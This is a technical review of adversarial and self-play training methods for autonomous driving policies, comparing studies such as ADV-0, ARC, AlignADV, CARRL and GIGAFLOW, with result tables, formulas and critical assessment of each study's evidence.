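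Counting the kinds of crash an adversary causes measures its variety more directly than counting its crashes. *AED* (2025), a system for finding weaknesses in driving policies, distinguishes between crashes during a left lane change, crashes during a right lane change and rear-end collisions. An adversary with a 90% success rate may still be poor for training if nearly all its crashes are rear-end collisions. These categories are coarse, however, and would not distinguish an adversary that always brakes at the same moment from one that varies its timing.

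One can also vary the adversary's randomness directly. ADV-0, the training framework in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, estimates the return $\hat J_k$ that the agent would get against each candidate path $k$, and picks a path with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\hat J_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\hat J_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the adversary favours the most damaging path. If one path's estimated return is higher than another's by $\tau$, the adversary picks it 0.37 times as often. The adversary almost always takes the most damaging path when $\tau$ is close to zero, and picks almost at random when $\tau$ is large.

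Agents trained at $\tau = 0.1$ did best. Those trained with $\tau$ near zero did worse, as did those trained at $\tau = 5$, where the attacks no longer exposed weaknesses consistently. The poor result near zero may be because a single repeated attack gives a narrow defence, or because, as the paper proposes, such an aggressive adversary overwhelms the agent early in training. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

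### The adversary counts only collisions

An adversary that searches only for collisions, as CAT does, does not specifically train the agent to make progress or stay on the road. ADV-0 instead scores attacks by the agent's total return, and some of its attacks make the agent stall or leave its planned route without crashing.

If this cause matters much, agents trained on the broader objective should have fewer failures of both kinds. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares agents trained with CAT to agents trained with a version of ADV-0 whose path generator stays frozen. The results are averages over six learning algorithms and five test environments.

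| Training adversary | Crash rate | Route completion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CAT*, which looks for collisions | 27.9% | 67.6% | 0.614 |
| ADV-0 with a frozen generator, which lowers the return | 25.8% | 68.3% | 0.613 |

The broader objective did slightly better, but the differences are smaller than the typical variation between training runs, which was about three percentage points for crashes and two for route completion. If the broader objective were the reason, the improvement should also appear mainly in cost, which counts safety violations in general. Instead, crashes fell by about two points while cost hardly moved. Any benefit could also come from more varied attacks, because ADV-0 picks paths at random with the probabilities above, while *CAT* always takes its highest-scoring path.

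Rewarding collisions may not be the best way to find them. In Sharif and Marijan's T-junction experiment, the adversary without the collision bonus was more damaging and converged faster in training than the one with it. A likely reason is that collisions are rare at first, so a reward for them gives an untrained adversary little to learn from.

### The adversary is too strong

Some attacks leave the agent no way out. Suppose a car swerves into the agent's door from the next lane and the agent gets −10 whether it brakes, swerves or accelerates. Many learning algorithms compare an action's expected return with the average for that state:

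$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return in that state under the agent's current policy. If every action leads to −10, then $V(s)$ is also −10 and the advantage $A(s,a)$ is zero for every action, so the crash gives the agent no information about what it should have done. The agent may still learn to avoid such situations by driving slowly, and Mei and colleagues argue that unsolvable attacks push agents towards excessive caution in this way.

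Ma and colleagues saw a related problem when their adversary was at full strength from the start. The agent could not recover from its early failures, and its performance stayed low.

Mei and colleagues tested the idea by removing unsolvable attacks from training. An attack is solvable if at least one policy can get through it safely. They approximated this by checking whether a hand-written expert driver that knows the future movements of every other vehicle could avoid a collision and complete at least 85% of its route. They then retrained *CAT*'s path generator on pairs of attacks to favour the solvable one, using the same kind of preference loss as SAGE.

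The number of unsolvable candidate paths fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.13%. The remaining attacks were about as varied as before and still dangerous, with the average minimum time to collision staying at about 0.58 seconds. Unsolvable paths had probably made up more than 4% of the attacks that the agent faced, because the adversary selects the paths most likely to cause a crash.

Mei and colleagues then trained agents in three kinds of traffic and tested them on 98 held-out scenes, with and without an adversary.

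| Training traffic | Crash rate, normal | Crash rate, adversarial | Route completion, normal | Route completion, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% | 65.8% |
| *CAT* | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% | 67.7% |
| *CAT* with the retrained generator | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% | 70.1% |

Removing unsolvable attacks improved every measure, and the agent needed 27% fewer steps to get its crash rate in normal traffic below 16%. The 1.2-point fall in crashes in normal traffic is within the variation between runs, but the 2.5-point fall in adversarial traffic is somewhat more convincing. Training on the original *CAT* attacks still produced a better agent than training on log replay, so the unsolvable attacks seem to have slowed learning but not prevented it.

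The expert is an imperfect test of whether an attack can be survived. It brakes when it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates away from one behind if the road ahead is clear. It has no rule for swerving, so some attacks that it fails to survive may be survivable. It may also survive some attacks that an agent unable to see the future could not.

### The adversary stops finding failures

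A frozen adversary keeps using attacks that worked on an earlier version of the agent. As the agent improves, more of these attacks fail, and the episodes begin to resemble ordinary driving near a car that behaves oddly. Mei and colleagues make the same point about a fixed set of dangerous scenes.

An adversary that adapts its choice of attack can also run out of effective attacks if it relies on a fixed traffic model, as *CAT* does. Once the agent can handle everything the model is likely to generate, its remaining weaknesses lie in behaviour to which the model assigns very low probability. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* gives this as the reason for retraining the generator alongside the agent.

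An experimenter can check whether an adversary is still useful for training by saving copies of the agent during training and testing each one against both that adversary and a newly trained one. If the old adversary's success rate falls towards zero while the new one still causes crashes, further training against the old one is unlikely to help much.

### ARC: fixed and adapting adversaries on a motorway

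*ARC*, the 2021 motorway experiment by Kuutti and colleagues, compares a fixed adversary with adversaries that keep learning. The adversary drives the car in front and has the same headway reward as in the 2020 experiment. The agent starts as an imitation policy and controls only the accelerator and brake. Its inputs are its own speed, the difference in speed between the two cars and the headway.

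Kuutti and colleagues first trained adversaries against the original agent, then trained both sides together. In place of a reward, the agent gets the adversary's training loss $L_A$, which the adversary tries to make small, and adjusts its weights to make that loss large. Its own loss is

$$L_P = -L_A + \lambda\,\lvert a_P - a_{IL}\rvert$$

where $a_P$ is the agent's chosen pedal position and $a_{IL}$ is the position that the original imitation policy would have chosen in the same state. The second term, a *distillation loss*, penalises the agent for departing from its original driving. The factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and is 50,000 except in one version where it is zero.

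In the joint training, the agent drove in 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 copies of the simulation at once, each with its own adversary. Training always totalled 2,500 episodes, so using more adversaries did not give the agent more practice. Two comparison agents, one with the distillation loss and one without it, trained against a single adversary that no longer learned.

Every agent then took two tests. In the naturalistic test, it followed ordinary lead cars on roads with varying grip, at speeds from 17 to 40 metres per second. In the adversarial test, Kuutti and colleagues trained five new attackers against the finished agent, for 2,500 episodes each. The collision counts for this test are averages over the five runs.

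| Agent | Mean headway, naturalistic test | Collisions, naturalistic test | Collisions per 2,500 episodes with a new attacker | Episodes until a collision with a new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation policy | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 | 245 |
| Fixed adversary, no distillation loss | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 | No collision |
| Fixed adversary | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 | 3 |
| 1 learning adversary | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 | 16 |
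| 5 learning adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 456 | 538 |
| 10 learning adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 224 | 532 |
| 25 learning adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 | 1,146 |
| 50 learning adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 | 775 |

The agent with no collisions was useless in traffic because it stayed an average of 585 metres behind the car in front, where no attacker could reach it. With the distillation loss, the agent trained against a fixed adversary drove closer but crashed in nearly every episode against a new attacker. Letting the single adversary keep learning cut these collisions by more than half, to 1,150, but the original policy had 800. Only agents trained against several learning adversaries improved on the original policy.

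The best result, 78 collisions, is a reduction of about 90%. Collisions may have risen to 320 with 50 adversaries because the training budget was fixed, which left about 50 episodes for each adversary compared with 100 in the group of 25. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that 50 episodes were too few for the agent to learn to counter each adversary.

During training with 25 adversaries, their average reward per step rose for about 1,000 episodes and then settled at around 0.5, which corresponds to a normal two-second headway. The agent had beaten them by that measure, but new attackers still caused 78 collisions, so beating the training adversaries did not prove that the agent was safe.

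This is early evidence from a simple task. The agent cannot steer, and only one vehicle can threaten it. The new attackers have the same controls and reward as the old ones, so the test does not cover attacks from another lane or from behind. The training method may also exaggerate the problem. The agent trains directly against the loss of a particular adversary network, so it may learn quirks of that network that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which observes only traffic and rewards, would miss.

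### Overfitting, general weakness and forgetting

An agent that crashes often against a new adversary may have overfitted to the one it trained against, but it may also drive poorly in all conditions, or have forgotten during training how to handle ordinary traffic. Three tests, each run before and after adversarial training, can separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Against the training adversary | Against new adversaries | In ordinary traffic |
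|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the adversary | Clearly better than before | Much less improvement, or worse | May be unchanged |
| General weakness | Still crashes often | Still crashes often | Still crashes often |
| Forgetting ordinary driving | May be better | May be better or worse | Worse than before |

The before-and-after comparison matters because even an agent with a broad defence would crash more often against a new adversary than against the old one if the new one is stronger.

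More than one explanation can apply at once. In *ARC*, the agent trained with the distillation loss against a fixed adversary had 55 collisions in ordinary driving, while the original policy had none. This is clear evidence of forgetting. Kuutti and colleagues also conclude that the agent overfitted. That is plausible, but they do not report its collisions against the adversary it trained with, and an agent that had become worse at everything could have produced the same two results.

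The agent trained against one learning adversary is a clearer case. New attackers made it crash more often than they made the original policy crash. Its ordinary driving was almost unchanged, with a mean headway of 2.02 seconds and no collisions, so neither forgetting nor a general decline explains the extra crashes well. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* describes the same pattern outside driving, in an agent that learned to resist one adversary but remained vulnerable when researchers repeated the attack.

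Nie and colleagues found that, in recorded traffic scenes, agents tend to do best against the generator that trained them. For example, the agent trained with *CAT* had the lowest collision rate of all the agents in *CAT*'s scenes. This suggests some specialisation, since a generally weak agent would do badly in those scenes too. But an agent can do best against its own adversary and still have improved against all the others, which is a much milder problem than the one in *ARC*.

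## Training against several adversaries or graded difficulty

One remedy for a narrow defence is to train the agent against several adversaries, so that it cannot succeed by learning to beat just one. Another is to control which attacks the agent faces as it improves, or how often it faces them. A third is to drop the adversary and train the agent in a very large amount of ordinary traffic.

### Populations of adversaries

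In early work on simple control tasks without traffic, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated walking robots against groups of adversaries (*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*). Each adversary adds its own signal to the robot's controls, up to a quarter of the robot's maximum. Traffic adversaries would instead move other vehicles, but one could train a population of them in the same way.

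They illustrate the weakness of a single adversary with the example of a robot learning to walk east in a side wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to push against a north wind and may become unstable once the wind stops. Adding randomness to the adversary's output helps little. With small variations the wind still comes from the north, and with large ones the gusts cancel out, so the robot never experiences a strong, steady wind from an unexpected side.

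Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Create one agent and $n$ adversaries, each with its own random starting weights.
2. For each episode, pick one adversary at random, with equal probabilities.
3. After a batch of episodes, update the agent on all of them, and update each adversary only on those in which it took part. An adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
4. Repeat with the updated networks.

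In the notation of the max-min problem, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\psi_i\in\Psi} J(\theta,\psi_i)$$

where $\psi_i$ stands for the parameters of adversary $i$. At any point in training, the agent is improving its average result against the current population. This can hide a weakness. An agent that fails 10%, 10% and 40% of the time against three adversaries has a better average than one that fails 25% of the time against each, although its worst case is worse.

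#### Swapped adversaries and altered robots

To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues repeated the training from different random starts and swapped the adversaries between runs. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three adversaries did about equally well against their own and those from other runs.

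The swapped adversaries were new to the agent, but they had the same controls and reward as the ones it trained with, and they had learned to attack a different agent. The test is therefore easier than facing an attacker trained against the finished agent, the kind Kuutti and colleagues used in their motorway experiment. Each three-adversary score is an average over three opponents, which could hide one bad result.

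In a further test, Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction of individual body parts and the floor in eight combinations that they had not used for training or for choosing settings. The table gives the mean return over these combinations and ten training runs. The last column is for agents trained with random mass and friction instead of an adversary (domain randomisation).

| Robot | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | Random mass and friction |
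|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population clearly helped the Hopper, helped the Half Cheetah somewhat and made almost no difference to the Ant. For the Hopper, three adversaries raised the return from about 1,170 to about 2,200 in five of the eight combinations. In the other three combinations, the return was only about 600, compared with about 560 for a robot trained with no adversary. Domain randomisation gave about 1,680 in those three, so the task was possible and the adversaries had not prepared the robot for it.

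#### The size of the population

On the Hopper, results improved up to three adversaries and then roughly declined up to eleven, the largest number tested. Total training stayed the same, so each adversary received less of it as the population grew. With 100,000 simulation steps per update, three adversaries get about 33,000 steps each and eleven get about 9,000. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the agent then learns to exploit poorly trained opponents, but they did not test this explanation. In the motorway experiment, collisions also rose again when the population grew from 25 to 50 on a fixed budget. The best population size evidently depends on the task and the training budget.

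#### Why a population may converge on one attack

Every adversary in the population has the same reward, which doesn't depend on what the others do. If each one found the most damaging attack on the current agent, all $n$ minima in the objective would be equal, and the objective would be the same as with a single adversary. Any benefit must therefore come from imperfect adversaries that are still learning and happen to attack in different ways.

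In the earlier game of cut-ins and tailgating, the differences between adversaries can disappear. Suppose two adversaries face an agent that always brakes. Neither gains anything by sticking to the less damaging attack, so both learn to tailgate, and the pair then goes through the same cycle as a single adversary would. If one had kept cutting in while the other kept tailgating, braking and swerving would each have led to a crash rate of 22.5%, and the agent would have had no reason to commit to either.

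Vinitsky and colleagues relied on random starting weights and noisy updates to keep the adversaries different from one another, and found this sufficient for their robots. They expect all the adversaries to become identical if the agent has only one way to fail. They also leave open whether populations help because the agent faces a mixture of attacks or because a larger group is more likely to contain one strong adversary.

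### Graded difficulty

Training against a population of adversaries varies the opponent, but it does not match the attacks to what the agent is ready to learn from. *From Attacks to Curricula*, by Mei and colleagues, introduces AlignADV, a system that combines solvable attacks with a method for choosing training scenes according to the agent's current ability.

The attacks come from *CAT*'s path generator, retrained to prefer paths that a hand-written expert driver can survive. If the expert fails against every path proposed for a scene, the method prefers the path that lets the expert complete more of its route, as long as the difference is over two percentage points. The generator therefore learns to produce milder attacks even from these scenes.

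#### Predicting what the agent can handle

Testing the agent in every scene at regular intervals would take too much simulation. Mei and colleagues instead train a network to predict the probability $\hat p$ that the current agent will get through a given scene. It has three kinds of input:

- the agent's actions in the 149 fixed states that represent its general driving behaviour;
- the actions it would take in 20 states that an earlier version of the agent met in this scene, including those closest to a collision;
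- estimates of the return that would follow those actions, some from the agent's own value networks and some from two expert agents trained beforehand.

The predictor learns from drives by agents saved at different stages of training and is then kept fixed. It correctly predicted success or failure in 72.9% of cases. In the 10% of cases where it predicted failure with the most confidence, it was right 88.5% of the time. The corresponding figures for a simple rule based on a cautious estimate of the return were 65.4% and 79.6%.

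Mei and colleagues describe the 149-state input as essential, but their ablation, which removed one input at a time, suggests otherwise. Without that input, accuracy fell only from 72.9% to 72.8%, and precision on the surest failures from 88.5% to 87.4%. Removing the summary statistics of the return estimates had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 69.8% and precision to 83.6%.

#### Choosing the scenes

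Every 25,000 training steps, the predictor rates all the scenes in a library. The probability of choosing scene $k$ is then

$$P(k)=\frac{1-\hat p_k}{\sum_j (1-\hat p_j)}$$

The agent trains more often on scenes with lower predicted success rates. If three scenes have predicted rates of 90%, 50% and 20%, it trains on them 7%, 36% and 57% of the time. The library holds 382 recorded scenes and up to five attacked versions of each. The chance of generating a new attack in an episode rises from zero to 90% by halfway through training, much like SAGE's schedule. When a scene already has five attacked versions, a new one replaces the oldest. The agent can therefore still meet some attacks aimed at earlier versions of itself, which may reduce forgetting.

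This curriculum always favours the scenes in which the agent is most likely to fail, rather than moving from easy scenes to hard ones. It relies on the expert check to remove scenes that nobody could survive. However, the expert knows the other vehicles' future movements. If only the expert can survive an attack, the agent's predicted chance of survival will stay near zero, and the scene will keep getting the highest weight.

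Mei and colleagues compared four ways of choosing scenes, all with the retrained generator.

| Choice of training scenes | Crash rate, normal | Crash rate, adversarial | Route completion, adversarial | Steps until normal crash rate is below 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% | 693,000 |
| Fixed difficulty scores | 14.7% | 35.5% | 66.2% | 876,000 |
| Agent's past results | 14.9% | 35.0% | 69.2% | 913,000 |
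| Predicted chance of failure | 11.8% | 31.4% | 71.7% | 564,000 |

The predictor gave the best results in every column. In normal traffic, it beat random choice by three points, slightly more than the variation of about two points between training runs. Its two-point advantage in adversarial traffic is smaller than the 3.5-point variation among the predictor-guided agents. Fixed difficulty scores and past results did no better than random choice overall, so a curriculum does not help in itself.

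The headline reduction of 40.6% in training steps is relative to agents trained with the original *CAT*. The reduction is about 19% relative to random choice among the same solvable attacks. Neither figure includes the preparation, which requires two expert agents and many recorded drives by partly trained ones. The predictor was not tested with the original generator, so the experiments do not show whether choosing scenes this way would help without the solvability training.

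#### Whether the test adversary was unseen

The 98 test scenes were new to every agent, but Mei and colleagues do not name the generator that attacked the agents in the adversarial tests. If it was the original *CAT*, one comparison agent had trained against it, and all the others except the one trained on plain recordings had trained against a closely related generator with the same traffic model and path-selection rule. If it was the retrained generator, the AlignADV agent had trained against it. The results are reasonable evidence of generalisation to new scenes, but they are little evidence of how the agents would handle adversaries built in another way.

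### A limited number of attacks

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the adversary an attack budget that limits how often it can act. Their system, CARRL, corrupts the agent's observations and does not control the other vehicles. A designer could limit a traffic adversary in a similar way, for example by letting it take over a car for only a second or two.

The agent must turn left across oncoming traffic in the simulator SUMO and controls only its acceleration. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and the adversary may attack in five of them. At each step the adversary decides whether to attack and, if so, which acceleration it will try to provoke. A search then looks for a small change to the agent's 26 input values that makes the agent's network produce that acceleration. For example, the adversary might make the agent speed up just as another car enters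 the junction.

The adversary receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, while the agent is rewarded for speed and penalised for crashing. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and the adversary gains nothing by merely slowing the agent down. The two train in turn, each while the other stays fixed.

With this budget, at most a sixth of the steps in a full-length episode contain an attack. Wei and colleagues store attacked and ordinary steps separately and draw half of each training batch from each store, so that the agent has enough practice with attacks without getting worse at ordinary driving. They also penalise the agent if an attack on its observations changes its action probabilities too much, as measured by the KL divergence between the probabilities with and without the attack.

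Without attacks, neither CARRL's agent nor one trained with the standard algorithm PPO ever crashed, but CARRL's drove more slowly, averaging 11.0 metres per second compared with 13.0. Under the weakest attacks, CARRL's agent crashed in 3.7% of episodes, while the best of six comparison agents crashed in 31.8%. Under the strongest attacks, the rates were 38.7% and 61.3%. CARRL's slower driving may account for some of these differences.

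#### The claim about overfitting

Wei and colleagues argue that alternating updates prevent the agent from overfitting to fixed patterns by exposing it to changing attacks. Alternation alone cannot guarantee this, as the cycle between cut-ins and tailgating shows. CARRL's store of up to a million past steps might help, because it may include attacks by earlier versions of the adversary. However, no experiment compares the alternating adversary with one that stops learning, so the effect of alternation is unknown.

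The closest their tests come to an unfamiliar attacker is a "continuous" one that can act at every step. It is CARRL's own adversary without the budget, so it has the same goal and corrupts the same inputs by the same method. Against it, Wei and colleagues report 26.83% fewer collisions for CARRL than for a version trained under continuous attack, but also a 6.5% lower success rate. More episodes therefore ended with the car neither crashing nor completing its turn, so some of the reduction in collisions came from the car waiting.

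Other tests changed the traffic density, which makes the scene unfamiliar but not the attack. Wei and colleagues trained each method from five random starts, so they could have run a swap test like the one on the walking robots, but they report none. The claim about overfitting is plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

The results give some support to limiting attacks during training. The version trained under continuous attack did worse than CARRL even without an attack, probably because it had seen too little normal driving.

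### Large-scale self-play

In *self-play*, copies of the agent control the surrounding traffic, so there is no separate adversary. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy this way for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Their results suggest that enough varied interaction with ordinary road users may substitute for an explicit adversary.

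The GIGAFLOW simulator puts up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on a map and gives each one places to reach. A single network controls them all. They receive rewards for reaching their goals and penalties for collisions, poor lane-keeping, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The sizes of these rewards and penalties vary randomly between road users. The network receives the values for the road user it is controlling but not for the others.

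As a result, some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a rare few drive against the traffic. The agent cannot know in advance which kind it will meet, so it must learn to handle them all. *TerraZero* (2026) points out another benefit: the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, so no designer has to plan the difficulty.

Competent traffic also produces many uneventful episodes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard training samples in which the chosen action turned out about as well as expected, which can be up to 80% of the total. This filter also tends to drop crashes that no action could have prevented. AlignADV's weighting would favour such scenes, so AlignADV needs a separate check for solvability.

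#### Results on outside benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy, without further training, on three benchmarks built by other groups. It beat the previous best system on each, although several of those systems were made for the benchmark they were tested on. The policy had not seen the roads in two of the benchmarks, and the surrounding traffic followed hand-written rules in all three. In one benchmark, CARLA, pedestrians may also run out in front of the car.

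On Waymax, which uses Waymo's recorded scenes, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, or 0.42%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They attribute 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by the benchmark's vehicles, such as swerving into the agent. These roughly 100 collisions are the most relevant ones here because an adversary would also try a sudden swerve, though a study of ordinary driving can reasonably set them aside. Running AlignADV's expert driver in the same scenes would give an independent estimate of how many could have been avoided.

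The policy averaged over three million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. However, it achieved this among copies of itself, all set to prioritise safety. The figure therefore measures how well the copies drive together, and is little evidence of how the policy would handle an opponent with other aims.

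#### Careless drivers and cooperative ones

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed the same approach with far less computing power and a map of Tartu, Estonia. They checked whether random penalties produce different drivers. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range, although such vehicles appear in only about a fifth of all pairs. The method therefore does create careless drivers, but they are still trying to reach their destinations and have no incentive to look for the agent's weaknesses.

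Their policies also relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. In 63 tests at junctions and roundabouts where the same policy drove both cars, there were no collisions, even though the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. This reliance led to collisions with the benchmark's rule-based cars. In 11% of the 56 Waymax failures that Sisask and colleagues examined, the agent moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. An agent can evidently overfit to cooperative traffic as well as to hostile traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the related concern that self-play policies may drift away from human habits and fail to coordinate safely with people.

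The better of these policies collided in 2.20% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW in the same table. More training may explain the gap, but so may differences in the map, network and reward details. Many of the policy's other failures were unrelated to scale or opponents. For example, it learned to avoid the red-light penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

### Compute, range of behaviour and held-out evidence

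| Method | Scale of training | Behaviour the agent faces | Most relevant held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary population, by Vinitsky and colleagues | 70 million steps per run | Interference with a robot's controls | Adversaries from other training runs; altered friction |
| AlignADV, by Mei and colleagues | 1 million steps, plus preparation | One attacking car per scene, on a path fixed in advance | 98 new scenes with an unnamed attack generator |
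| CARRL, by Wei and colleagues | One workstation graphics card | Up to five corrupted observations per episode | The same adversary with no attack budget |
| GIGAFLOW, by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 1 trillion steps | Up to 150 road users, from cautious to reckless, none trying to cause a crash | Three outside benchmarks with rule-based traffic |

GIGAFLOW processes about 1.2 million steps a second, which is more than AlignADV's entire online training budget. A full run takes just under ten days on a machine with eight GPUs. At the stated rate of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000, which many research groups could afford. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that self-play generally needs billions of steps, which is impractical in a slower simulator such as MetaDrive.

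A population of adversaries is cheaper to add to an existing method. Vinitsky and colleagues found that extra adversaries did not lengthen training, because the computer can process them together, and they estimate that all their experiments cost about $180. In traffic, though, adversaries with the same controls and reward could still do only what those controls allow.

GIGAFLOW offers the widest range of ordinary behaviour, but its road users all share the same vehicle dynamics and the same way of generating goals, and differ mainly in the settings fed to one network (*SHRED*, 2026). Pedestrians, cyclists and lorries may therefore behave more alike than they do on real streets.

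GIGAFLOW has by far the strongest held-out results for unfamiliar roads and ordinary traffic, with tens of thousands of test scenes compared with AlignADV's 98. The population method has the most direct evidence about unseen adversaries, but only for walking robots. None of the four studies froze the finished agent and trained a new attacker against it. For GIGAFLOW, that would be the most direct test of the rival view, because a policy that had learned general caution from ordinary traffic should perform reasonably well against the attacker, while one that depended on cooperative neighbours should not.

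## Searching for new failures as the agent improves

ADV-0 uses *iterative preference learning* (IPL) to retrain its traffic model alongside the agent, so that the adversary does not run out of effective attacks as the agent improves. According to *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the agent then overfits less because the adversary keeps finding varied failures. The paper's experiments reasonably support retraining the adversary, but they do not establish that variety is why it helps.

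### The ADV-0 loop

The adversary begins as a copy of DenseTNT, the traffic-prediction model behind *CAT* and SAGE. A second copy stays frozen as a reference for ordinary traffic. After every five updates of the driving agent, the adversary gets a block of training on batches of 32 scenes. In each scene it goes through four steps:

1. The generator proposes 32 candidate paths for the attacking vehicle.
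2. ADV-0 estimates the return that the agent would earn against each one.
3. It forms pairs in which one candidate is clearly more damaging than the other.
4. It adjusts the generator to make the more damaging path of each pair more probable.

The agent trains next. For each episode, the updated generator proposes 32 paths, and ADV-0 picks one at random, with damaging paths more likely to be chosen. The agent drives against that path and learns from the episode using an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

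#### Estimating the return

Simulating all 32 candidates would take too long, so ADV-0 compares each one with the paths that the agent has recently driven in the same scene:

$$\hat J(Y)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}R(E_i,Y)$$

Here $Y$ is a candidate path and $E_1$ to $E_5$ are the agent's last five paths. $R(E,Y)$ is the reward the agent would have collected on path $E$ if the other car had followed $Y$. It is calculated like the agent's real reward, but without the small speed bonus. If the agent has never driven the scene, ADV-0 first has it drive once under log replay.

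Suppose the route is 60 metres long and the agent reached the end on all five stored drives. A drive is then worth 60 + 10 = 70 points if the other car stays clear. If the other car hits the agent after 30 metres, the drive ends there and is worth 30 − 10 = 20 points.

| Candidate path | Stored drives that it hits | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp swerve | 5 of 5 | 20 |
| Late merge | 4 of 5 | 30 |
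| Slow drift | 1 of 5 | 60 |

ADV-0's objective covers every kind of lost reward, but its stored drives, as in *CAT*, cannot react to the candidate. A candidate can therefore lower its estimate only by colliding with them, and early collisions lower it most. A car that would make the agent stop, but doesn't collide with any stored drive, gets the same estimate as a car that stays in its lane.

#### Retraining the generator

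ADV-0 keeps a pair of candidates only if their estimated returns differ by more than 5 points and their paths lie more than 2 metres apart:

$$\hat J(Y_l)-\hat J(Y_w)>5 \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert Y_w-Y_l\rVert>2$$

$Y_w$ is the preferred path, with the lower return for the agent, and $Y_l$ is the other one. The first condition removes close calls, which the estimate may get wrong, and the second removes near-duplicates. In the example, the returns differ by 10, 30 and 40 points, so all three pairs meet the first condition. The generator then trains to reduce the same kind of loss as SAGE's:

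$$L=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(Y_w,Y_l)\in B}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{G(Y_w)}{G_0(Y_w)}-\log\frac{G(Y_l)}{G_0(Y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $B$ is a batch of pairs and $|B|$ is its size. $G$ and $G_0$ are the probabilities that the generator being trained and the frozen copy assign to a path. The logistic function $\sigma$ and the factor $\beta=0.05$ are the same as in SAGE.

The paper describes the loss as a negative log-likelihood but prints this formula without the minus sign. Minimising the printed version would train the generator towards the weaker attacks.

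SAGE ranks its paths by fixed formulas for danger and realism, while ADV-0 re-ranks them as the agent changes. Suppose the agent learns to brake early for the swerve, and the two cars collide in only one of its last five drives. The swerve's estimated return then rises from 20 to 60, and the late merge ranks above it. The loss uses only the order of the two paths, so a pair that differs by 6 points counts as much as one that differs by 40.

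The loss comes from a trade-off between damage and realism. For a fixed agent, the ideal adversary solves

$$\max_G\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\left[-J(Y)\right]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(G\,\Vert\,G_0)$$

The first term rewards attacks that lower the agent's return $J$. The second charges the generator for departing from ordinary traffic, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The temperature $\tau$ sets the price. The solution is

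$$P^*(Y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,G_0(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If ordinary drivers merge five times as often as they swerve, this adversary will swerve more often than it merges only if the swerve costs the agent at least $\tau\log 5$, or about $1.6\,\tau$, more than the merge does.

$Z$ can't be computed in practice because it is a sum over every possible path. Preference training avoids this problem by comparing two paths in the same scene, which have the same $Z$, so it cancels out. The paper also proves theorems about an idealised version of this game.

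### How random the attacks are

ADV-0 picks each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{-\hat J/\tau}$, so the variety of its attacks depends on the units of the return. Dividing the three estimates above by 100, to get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, changes the probabilities greatly.

| Returns and temperature | Sharp swerve | Late merge | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 100, $\tau=0.1$ | 72% | 27% | 1% |
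| Divided by 100, $\tau=5$ | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Raw points, $\tau=0.1$ | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Raw points, $\tau=5$ | 88% | 12% | 0.03% |

The paper doesn't mention scaling the returns. Its 5-point margin for preference pairs also suggests that it uses raw returns, at least at that stage, since two returns between 0 and 1 cannot differ by 5. With raw returns and the chosen temperature of 0.1, a path that lets the agent progress one metre further than the worst path does would be about 20,000 times less likely to be chosen. Some randomness would remain, because paths that hit the same stored drives at the same moments get equal estimates.

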